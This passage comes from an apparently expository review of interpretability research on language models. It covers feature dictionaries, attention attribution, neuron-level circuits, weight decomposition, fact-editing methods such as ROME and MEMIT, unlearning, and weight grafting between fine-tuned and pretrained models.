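Some features followed other numerical patterns. One promoted even end years after odd start years, and in ordinary text it fired on words like "and" in "pros and cons", just before the second half of a contrast. Another favoured multiples of five. One influential feature promoted small years, the opposite of what the task requires. For several features, the strongest triggers in ordinary text suggested a different role from their measured effects on the years. Goodfire suggests that aggregating over more prompts might filter out some distracting features. Selecting features using a single start year would also make narrow ones more likely to appear. Even so, two sets of learned features led to different accounts of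 the same computation in the same model, so a clear account from one dictionary may partly reflect how researchers trained that dictionary.

The scores that researchers use to judge dictionaries don't establish which account is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A dictionary can also score well while splitting one of the model's features into several narrower ones. In a related problem called absorption, a broad feature fails to fire in some cases that fit its label because a narrower feature fires instead.

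### Why a head looked where it did

Freezing attention makes attribution graphs linear but removes the QK circuit from the explanation. The graph shows what a head carried from one position to another through its OV circuit, but not why the head attended to the source position. In the "DAG" example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by affecting attention.

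For some prompts, attention is the main thing to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model copied the name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain why the model attended to the earlier "Sally".

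Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ W_QK · vⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the position that attends, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position it attends to, and vᵢ and vⱼ are their directions. The largest terms show which pairs of features caused the head to attend to that position.

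One also needs to know which heads mattered for a given edge, which is difficult in transcoder graphs because edges can span many layers. At each layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all, so with 16 heads per layer and five intervening layers there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. With this method, connections through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt at hand.

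On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that retrieve the name seem to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". Suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only in the QK circuits of the relevant heads made the model stop copying "Sally" and predict common names for aunts instead.

They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that other heads otherwise compensate, as in the Hydra effect.

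The method also partly explained how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The relevant heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed which letter the model chose.

The softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores at every position, so a full explanation would also have to show why a head didn't attend elsewhere. The terms for other positions are available, but researchers still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

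### The case for neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error, because their contributions add up to exactly what the MLP writes, and they need no extra training. Arora and colleagues argue that the usual objection to neurons, that explaining a behaviour takes too many of them, comes largely from poor comparisons. These often used MLP outputs instead of MLP activations, and the rest of the problem was the method for deciding which neurons matter.

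They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, and tested the selection on 40 new pairs. Let m be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They measured

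faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

where "circuit" means that all other units are fixed at their average activations, and "none" means that every unit is. Completeness uses the same formula, but with only the circuit fixed at its averages. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the difference is 4 logits in the full model and 0 with every unit fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the model without the circuit gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

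Ablating every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much m changes when an activation changes slightly. A single gradient can mislead because the model is nonlinear. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, move the activation in small steps from its value on the counterfactual sentence to its value on the original:

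attribution = (a − a′) × average of ∂m/∂a between a′ and a

where a and a′ are the neuron's activations on the original and counterfactual sentences. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each of which needs a separate backward pass through the model. The result can still be noisy in deep models.

The alternative, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It freezes the nonlinear parts of the calculation (the normalisation scales, the attention weights and the logistic factor in the Swish function) at their values on the current sentence, then takes the gradient of the linear model that remains. For an input of 2, Swish outputs 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. Multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient gives 2.18, which overstates the contribution, but freezing the factor at 0.88 gives exactly 1.76. When a gated neuron multiplies two readings, the ordinary gradient method attributes the whole product to each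 reading, so RelP halves both attributions.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, the gap disappeared, and circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model, so RelP's simplifications affect which neurons it selects but not the scores. The results also held when they selected neurons without using the counterfactual sentences.

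A list of neurons doesn't show how they interact, and there are far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. That is too many connections to read, and they acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

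Arora and colleagues also tried a task with an intermediate step: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with its capital. Lindsey and colleagues had traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using cross-layer transcoders, and Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

RelP found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer. The researchers picked 23 of these whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into groups for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Rescaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group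 made the model name the capitals of other states.

In a majority of 50 questions of this type, changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group replaced the capital with the state as the top answer. So a single neuron can have a large and predictable effect, at least when researchers push it to unusual values.

The evidence for the labels is weaker than the evidence from the interventions. The 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Even so, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The method that produced the descriptions also rewards them for predicting a neuron's activations, and that kind of score proved unreliable for GPT-2 neurons. The results show that neurons can support an account like the one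 from transcoders, but they leave the role of the other 234 neurons largely unexplained.

A small exploratory project, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, found a similar contrast in Gemma-2-2B. Most neurons responded to too many things to interpret, but ranking them by effect picked out one neuron in layer 19. Adding activation from a prompt about San Francisco to this neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt from near zero to 15.4%. The result covers only one neuron and one pair of prompts, but it also suggests that selecting neurons by their effects makes them easier to work with.

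### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Neurons and learned features both describe activations. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ꜀ u꜀ v꜀ᵀ

Each piece maps an input x to (v꜀ · x) u꜀, so it detects a single input direction and writes along a single output direction. The pieces and a remainder term sum exactly to the original matrix. The singular value decomposition described earlier for attention heads has the same form, but Bushnaq and colleagues allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so their method can separate mechanisms that use overlapping directions.

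A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so adversarial parameter decomposition needs a way to choose among them. It looks for one in which as few pieces as possible matter on any given input. The other pieces must pass the strict removal test described earlier, which includes the most damaging combinations. Suppose two pieces write 10 and −10 along the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so they would pass a test that always removes all the unneeded pieces together. But removing only one ruins the output, and an adversarial search looks for such cases. An earlier version of the method tried random combinations, which can miss the worst ones.

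Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into weight components. They report that these components gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active units than features from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. The components were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and showed less splitting. This is promising, but the experiments don't show that the method scales to a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than 100 times larger.

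The method also works on attention layers, where transcoders don't apply directly. Most of the pieces there span several heads. For example, one piece of a query matrix responds to certain forms of verbs such as "to be". Together with a piece of the key matrix, it detects "it" followed by one of these verbs, which helps the model distinguish different uses of "it". This would be hard to find by examining heads one at a time, because no single head contains the whole computation.

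Weight components are made of the model's own weights, so researchers can edit them directly. In what they call a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand a part of the model that helps predict words for emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they had expected. By contrast, an edit to a transcoder feature would first have to be translated into changes to the MLP, and there is no simple way to do that.

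### Choosing between units

No study has compared all these units on the same model and task, so the available figures measure different things.

| Unit | How closely it matches the model | Number involved | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Exactly, if one includes all of them | About 200 for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B | None |
| Sparse autoencoder features | At least 65% of variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet | Fewer than 300 active per token | Train a dictionary for each layer of interest |
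| Cross-layer transcoder features | Same top token on 50% of harder prompts in an 18-layer model | About 100 active per token | Train one large dictionary for all layers |
| Rank-one weight pieces | Exactly, with the remainder term | A small fraction active on any input | Decompose every matrix, so far in a 67M-parameter model |

The evidence on which unit gives the smaller description seems to conflict. Transcoder features gave a smaller description of the greater-than task than neurons did, but neurons matched sparse autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement. The selection method probably explains part of this difference, since Dunefsky and colleagues ranked neurons by variance and Arora and colleagues ranked them by estimated effect. The greater-than comparison also used GPT-2, which has ordinary MLPs, while the agreement comparison used Llama, which has gated ones. Arora and colleagues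 suggest that gating may let a layer hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. Rerunning the greater-than comparison with neurons selected by RelP would help separate these explanations.

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but other researchers can reuse it. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe public software that uses existing transcoders to draw attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. For a model without published transcoders, or for many versions of a model during training, using neurons takes much less compute because it avoids training a dictionary for each one.

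Learned features are often the most convenient units for describing how a model processes a prompt. They are less suited to finding where the model stores knowledge, because a transcoder's parameters are separate from the model's. A feature labelled "Texas" may accurately predict an MLP's output without identifying the weights that connect Dallas with Texas. Neurons and weight components consist of the model's own parameters, so researchers can change them and test whether the model's knowledge changes.

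## Editing weights as a test of where a fact is stored

Suppose researchers change some weights in one MLP, and the model then places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. This edit shows that the fact was stored in those weights only if changing weights elsewhere would not have worked just as well. Few of the early editing studies checked this for individual facts.

### Knowledge neurons

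In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They gave BERT prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron's activation at the blank added to the probability of the right answer, and kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum.

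Some of these neurons might respond to the wording of the prompt instead of the fact, so Dai and colleagues repeated the search with differently worded prompts, almost nine per relation on average, and kept only the neurons that most wordings shared. They adjusted the required share of wordings until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained. The final average of 4.13 is therefore small partly because they chose that range.

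Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to the neurons with the highest activations, selected in the same way, had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09, so some of the neurons probably represent the relation or the type of answer.

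"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" changed a fact by editing the output vectors of its neurons, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of the new one. The model then ranked the new answer first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when the edited neurons were chosen at random.

This shows that the neurons influence the answer, but it is weak evidence that they store the fact. The method only uses activations at the blank, where BERT makes its prediction, and most of the neurons it found were in the top layers. A neuron there can pass on an answer that earlier layers have retrieved. Adding a large multiple of a word's embedding to the neuron's output vector will push the prediction towards that word whenever the neuron is active, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

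### ROME: adding one entry to a linear memory

Meng and colleagues edited the MLP at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had found strong effects. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the down-projection matrix W as a memory. The key k is the whole vector of MLP activations, whereas in the earlier account of MLPs as memories each neuron had its own key. The value v is the MLP output, so v = Wk.

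Let the columns of K be the keys the layer already uses, and the columns of V the values it stores for them. ROME assumes that W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The aim is a new matrix Ŵ that stores one new pair exactly and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

The constraint adds one term to the condition, where λ is a vector still to be determined:

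Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + λkᵀ

Subtracting the first condition from this one, and writing C for K Kᵀ, gives

(Ŵ − W) C = λkᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting this into Ŵk = v gives λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, which is why it has rank one. For any other vector of activations x, the MLP output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every output therefore moves in the same direction, by an amount that depends on how much the input x overlaps with the new key k. C⁻¹ reduces this overlap along directions that are common in ordinary text. For example, if there are two neurons, C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and k = (1, 1), then the input (1, 0), which activates only the busier neuron, receives 20% of the change that k receives, while (0, 1) receives 80%. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text, so the edit doesn't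 require a list of what the layer stores.

They compute the key by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings placed before the subject. They use gradient descent to find the value, an MLP output vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". This search does not involve examining how the model stored "Seattle".

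### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes how the two methods differ: ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT treats the new pairs as further terms in the squared error. With new keys K₁ and values V₁, it minimises

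‖ŴK − V‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains the solution. Subtracting the condition for the old pairs leaves an equation in the update alone, which gives

Ŵ − W = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the two-neuron example, this update moves the output only 56% of the way to the new value, whereas ROME moves it all the way. MEMIT also divides the required change among several neighbouring layers, which are layers 3–8 in GPT-J according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). A successful MEMIT edit is therefore even weaker evidence that any single layer stores the fact.

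### What the edits achieved

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts from CounterFact. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other places in Seattle, on which the model still prefers the old answer. The results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL were:

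| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three. The new fact also affected free text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at the 18th of 48 layers. The researchers took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that these MLPs store facts.

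Later evaluations found side effects that these scores had missed. The neighbourhood test changes the subject and keeps the relation, whereas Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, mostly kept the subject and changed the relation. For example, changing the next Olympic host city to Los Angeles should not change the model's answer about how often the Games take place. In GPT-J, ROME inserted 99.2% of the new facts, but only 37.4% of the answers to one set of such questions stayed the same. For MEMIT the figures were 99.5% and 53.2%.

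ROME's choice of key is enough to explain much of the problem, which Pan and colleagues attribute to imprecise localisation. When a sentence starts with the subject, the activations at the subject's last token are the same whatever question follows, so the edited layer writes the new value in every case.

Their own method selects neurons by how much they directly add to the old answer's logit at the end of the prompt, where the relation is known. It inserted 99.8% of the facts and left 84.2% of the other answers unchanged, although the generated text became more repetitive. So researchers can change a fact almost every time by editing weights chosen at either the subject or the end of the prompt.

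Edits also interfere with each other. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to apply edits to GPT-J one after another. The neighbourhood score fell steadily with both methods. The model also lost some of the earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

### Tracing does not predict where an edit works

If a successful edit reveals where a fact is stored, each fact should be easiest to edit in the layers where tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 16–20. The researchers applied ROME at nine different layers and measured success as

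rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new answer before or after the edit. They compared this with the share of the old answer's probability that tracing restored at the same layer, using windows of five layers.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

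The regression result partly reflects a ceiling. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This ceiling is also the main problem with using editing to locate facts, because a test that succeeds at almost every layer can't show where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues also got similar results with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset.

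*Does Localization Inform Editing?* then tries four more tasks meant to make editing more like tracing. The edits make the model give the answer it would give if the subject were noisy, erase the original fact, strengthen it, or make the model give it despite a noisy subject. The paper repeats all the tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Tracing results never explain more than an extra 3.2% of the variance in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explains. They help most in the last task, which uses the same corrupted input as tracing, but even there the choice of layer matters far more.

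The averages from Meng and colleagues can still be right. Middle layers may be the best place to edit in general, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it.

### Edits at randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the same question about attention heads and truthfulness. Earlier researchers had trained a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then chosen the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding a "truthful" vector to the outputs of these heads made the model Alpaca-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

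Wang and Veitch got clearly worse results when they applied the same method to 16 sets of 16 random heads. This may not confirm the localisation, because the method derives the added vector from the same activations that it uses to select the heads, and could therefore produce poor vectors for heads it did not select.

They therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. If o is the combined output of all heads in a layer and W is the layer's output matrix, the edit adds

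(a · o) × W b

to the residual stream. Training chooses a and b to favour truthful answers over false ones, and b can be nonzero only for the selected heads. With this edit, the 16 located heads did about as well as an edit to the output matrices of all heads. But the 16 random heads often did just as well. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the full edit, and none of these had an accurate classifier.

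The restriction to one head applies only to b, which determines what the edit writes. The strength a · o can depend on every head in the layer, so a "single-head" edit can use information from the other 31 heads. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency that many small changes might affect, unlike a single fact about the Space Needle. Even so, the experiment shows why a comparison with random locations needs an edit optimised separately for each location.

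### Shallow patterns and weak edits

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar. Using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", they looked for the neurons in BERT that match a determiner to its noun. They found one for singular determiners and one for plurals. The search selected the plural neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and never for singular pairs.

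Zeroing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with words not used in the search, such as "several" and "multiple". It also affected "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but can precede singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The neuron could also represent plural meaning, since "scattered" usually describes several things.

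BERT's accuracy on these sentences fell only from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop among the four types of agreement they list. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the new answer in 1.66–47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Redundancy or self-repair could make the selected neurons' effect look weaker than it is, but the result shows that these neurons don't determine the answer alone.

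ROME changed the answer in 96–100% of the tests, but the changes did not carry over to closely related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

Niu and colleagues infer that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The failure to reverse a fact is weak evidence for this, because Meng and colleagues had already noted that each direction needs its own edit, and models often fail to learn the reverse of a fact in ordinary training too. The failure with "tooth pain" is stronger evidence, because the edit seems to depend on the wording of the subject. But ROME might have written a narrower association than the model's original one.

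### Neurons that depend on the question

One response to weak edits is that researchers should have looked for neurons tied to a question rather than to a fact. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) selected neurons separately for each wording of a fact, then measured the share of all the selected neurons that appeared for at least two wordings. If the selected neurons are A, B and C for one wording and A, D and E for another, the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

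In Llama 3 8B, all three selection methods classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. These facts scored about 0.03 on average. This percentage depends on the cut-off between consistent and inconsistent facts, but even the consistent facts averaged less than 0.2.

The edits confirmed the difference between consistent and inconsistent facts. When the researchers erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the erasure score was 0.34 for that wording and 0.04 for the others, where 1 would be complete success. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 for that wording and 0.30 for the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but it also increased the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on ordinary text by 105%, compared with 5% when only one wording's neurons were erased.

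Chen and colleagues propose "query localisation", in which neurons are tied to a particular question and attention selects which ones to activate. Another reading is that the fact is stored in a fixed place near the subject, and the selected neurons only help produce the answer in a particular sentence. That would fit Dai and colleagues' method, which chose neurons at the position of the prediction. Noise in how the neurons were chosen could also lower the overlap.

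### Editing a necessary step

Hase and colleagues suggest instead that an edit in a layer that doesn't store the fact may work by overriding what other layers contribute to the residual stream. Suppose the layers that store "Seattle" raise its logit by 3, and an edit elsewhere raises the logit of "Paris" by 8. The model will answer "Paris" even though the weights that produced "Seattle" are unchanged.

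On this view, a successful edit identifies a place from which one can control the answer. Later components must read information that passes through that place, but the model need not store the original fact there. Hase and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis. They find it somewhat surprising because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that the layer at which information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

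Comparing edits at many locations gives more information than a single successful edit. Park and Jo did this in LLaDA and Dream, the two diffusion language models in which they had also traced facts. They used MEMIT to edit 500 facts at a time and varied the token position and the range of layers. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, still worked well at its first token, and were much weaker after the subject. This agrees with the tracing results on token position. Edits succeeded across a wide range of layers, and the best range overlapped with the traced range but did not match it, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits directly.

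Their results also show that an edit can be fitted too narrowly to one situation. In diffusion models, edits worked for one-token answers but were much less reliable for longer ones. The search for the new value had used a fully masked answer, but the model fills in a longer answer over several steps, so its input at later steps is a partly completed answer. Including these intermediate states in the search restored much of the performance. The problem had not been apparent on CounterFact because about 98% of its answers are a single token in LLaDA.

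In one case, tracing seems to have helped. Wang and colleagues traced formulas and verbal descriptions of rules to earlier layers than worked examples, then edited the two groups of layers separately. Across four models, this beat the best alternative by 50 percentage points on consistency between the three forms and by 14 on applying the new rule to numbers. However, the new method edited formulas and descriptions together, while the alternatives edited each form independently, so the gain may come from joint editing instead of the choice of layers. Swapping the two groups of layers would help separate these explanations.

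### Using an edit to find related features

An edit can help interpret a model even if it doesn't reveal where a fact was stored. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) uses edits to find the features involved in a fact. It edits Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, for example to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compares attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit. Both graphs use the same cross-layer transcoder, trained on the original model, so they draw on the same set of features. Features that become active after the edit may help predict "Rome", and those that become inactive may help predict "Paris".

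This is not enough, because a single edit changes too much. Across 500 edits, newly active features made up 94.4% of the graph after the edit. Friedman and Song measured how much features changed on prompts about neighbouring facts, which the edit should leave alone, and discarded features that changed no more on the edited fact than on those prompts. This left 14.0% of the graph on the side of the new answer and 3.2% on the side of the old one. They then ranked features by how much their activation and influence on the answer had changed.

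To test the ranking, they patched the top 5% of features on each side into the unedited model for 24 facts. Without the filter, the features for the new answer raised its logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by their influence in the whole graph. The method had no clear advantage for suppressing the old answer, and with the filter it did worse, lowering the logit by 24.8 compared with 35.3 for features chosen by influence. The edit therefore helps find features that promote a new answer, but ordinary influence scores are as good or better for finding those behind the original one.

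The edit also makes the transcoder less reliable. The replacement score measures how much of the path from input to answer runs through features rather than reconstruction errors. On edited prompts, its median fell by about 0.3. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on neighbouring facts.

Some of this damage is unavoidable because the transcoder imitates the original MLPs, so whatever the edited weights add to an MLP's output must appear as error. The graph can show how later features respond to the edit, but it mostly leaves out the edit itself. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations over general text did not restore the score, perhaps because such text rarely involves the edited fact.

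### Erasing a fact instead of changing it

Where a fact is stored should matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model, than for editing. An edit can insert "Paris" by overriding the original fact, but removing "Seattle" permanently requires changing whatever produces it.

So far, using localisation to choose which weights to edit has not reliably improved erasure. Dai and colleagues set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero for each of four kinds of personal information. BERT's perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on birthplaces and from 28.0 to 38.3 on citizenship, while its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1% and 4.2% respectively. The damage was quite specific, but it did not remove the information. A perplexity of 38.3 means that BERT still gave the right country a probability of roughly 1 in 38. For birthplaces, the probability of the right answer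 was very low even before the edit.

Hase and colleagues expected tracing to be more useful for erasing a fact than for replacing it, but it predicted the success of erasing no better than the success of replacing. Editing the knowledge neurons of Chen and colleagues either suppressed one wording of an inconsistent fact or damaged the model's general predictions.

A better understanding of the mechanism might still help. Editing the heads that extract the attribute could stop the model from answering while leaving "Seattle" readable in the subject's representation. Editing the MLPs that enrich the subject could keep "Seattle" from reaching that representation, if the model has no other path to the fact. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers can ask about the fact in new formats, look for it in the subject's residual stream, and train the model briefly on related facts to see whether the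 erased one returns. The erasure scores above measure only the model's predictions right after the edit, so they can't show whether the fact is gone or the model has just stopped expressing it.

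## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that gives an existing model new facts or behaviours. It leaves the architecture unchanged, so every matrix in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original. Any difference in how the two models respond to the same prompt must therefore come from their weights. Researchers can copy a few matrices or neurons from one model into the other and test whether this transfers the new behaviour. Unlike patching an activation, copying weights does not carry over the results of computations in the other model's earlier layers.

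This design finds only what training changed. If the behaviour depends on a component that fine-tuning did not change, copying that component will have no effect.

### Grafting weights one token at a time

An ordinary graft produces one hybrid model that processes the whole prompt. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, switched weights from token to token. For component c at position t, their model uses

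W_c(t) = the fine-tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1, or the pretrained weights if γ_c(t) = 0

where the experimenter chooses every γ. For example, the fine-tuned weights can process an actor's name while the pretrained weights process the rest of the sentence. Later positions then attend to the keys and values that the fine-tuned weights computed at the name.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on made-up facts about films. They built three datasets of 1,000 records, each naming a film, two actors and details such as the genre. The first dataset had real actors in invented films, the second had invented actors in invented films, and the third had real films with their casts shuffled. The researchers used ten templates to turn each record into short articles and questions. In the test, the model had to complete the prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie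 with" with the co-star's name, and an answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's top five predictions.

In all four models, using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token nearly restored the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places restored almost none of it. In some cases, using them at the name alone or at the last token alone was enough, so there seem to be two routes to the answer. In the enrichment route, the fine-tuned weights add the co-star to the representation of the first actor, and the pretrained weights can extract it from there. In the recall route, the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token, even though the pretrained weights that processed the name were never trained on the new fact.

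The last token of the test prompt, "with", comes just before the answer and also helps to express the relation. To find out which of these matters, the researchers tried "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named", where the last token doesn't express the relation. The results were similar, so the position just before the answer seems to be what matters.

These grafts show where in the sentence the fine-tuned weights are needed, but they can't identify which weights store the fact, because the model applies the same matrices at every position and the experiments swapped all of them at once.

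### Separating the task from the fact

Fine-tuning on film facts teaches a model both who starred with whom and what kind of answer the prompt calls for. To separate the two, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse. They trained a task model on each pair of actors in one order only and a relation model on both orders, then tested the order that the task model had not seen. Both models have learned how to continue such a sentence, but only the relation model has learned the answer.

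They next grafted weights from the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the accuracy. Adding the query, key and value matrices made little difference, while grafting the MLPs without the output matrices did worse. Copying an output matrix without its value matrix would make no sense between unrelated models, because only the product of the two matrices has a fixed meaning. Here both models come from the same pretrained weights, so their value vectors are probably still aligned.

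Another experiment put weights from two other models into the pretrained model. The task model supplied the attention weights, and the relation model supplied the output matrices and MLPs at the last token. The recall route worked only if the task model's attention weights were also used at the first actor's name. The late weights therefore seem to contain something specific to the pair of actors, but they depend on attention to deliver information about the first actor in a usable form.

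Attention can be essential to recall without storing the fact, so this result need not conflict with the 2023 experiments of Geva and colleagues, in which knocking out attention harmed recall more than knocking out MLPs. Knocking out attention also removes the model's general ability to carry information about the subject to the end of the prompt, whereas the graft keeps that ability and replaces only what changed when the model learned the new facts. The facts also differ, since Geva and colleagues studied ones that the models had learned in pretraining.

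The recall route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL also kept much more of its accuracy than the other models when only the last token used pretrained weights. Nief and colleagues suggest that other positions can extract the co-star from the enriched name and pass it on. They suspect that newer models have more expressive attention, but the four models also differ in depth, activation function, position encoding and training data. Choe and colleagues found other differences in recall between model families. They considered architecture and how models split names into tokens as explanations, but left the cause open.

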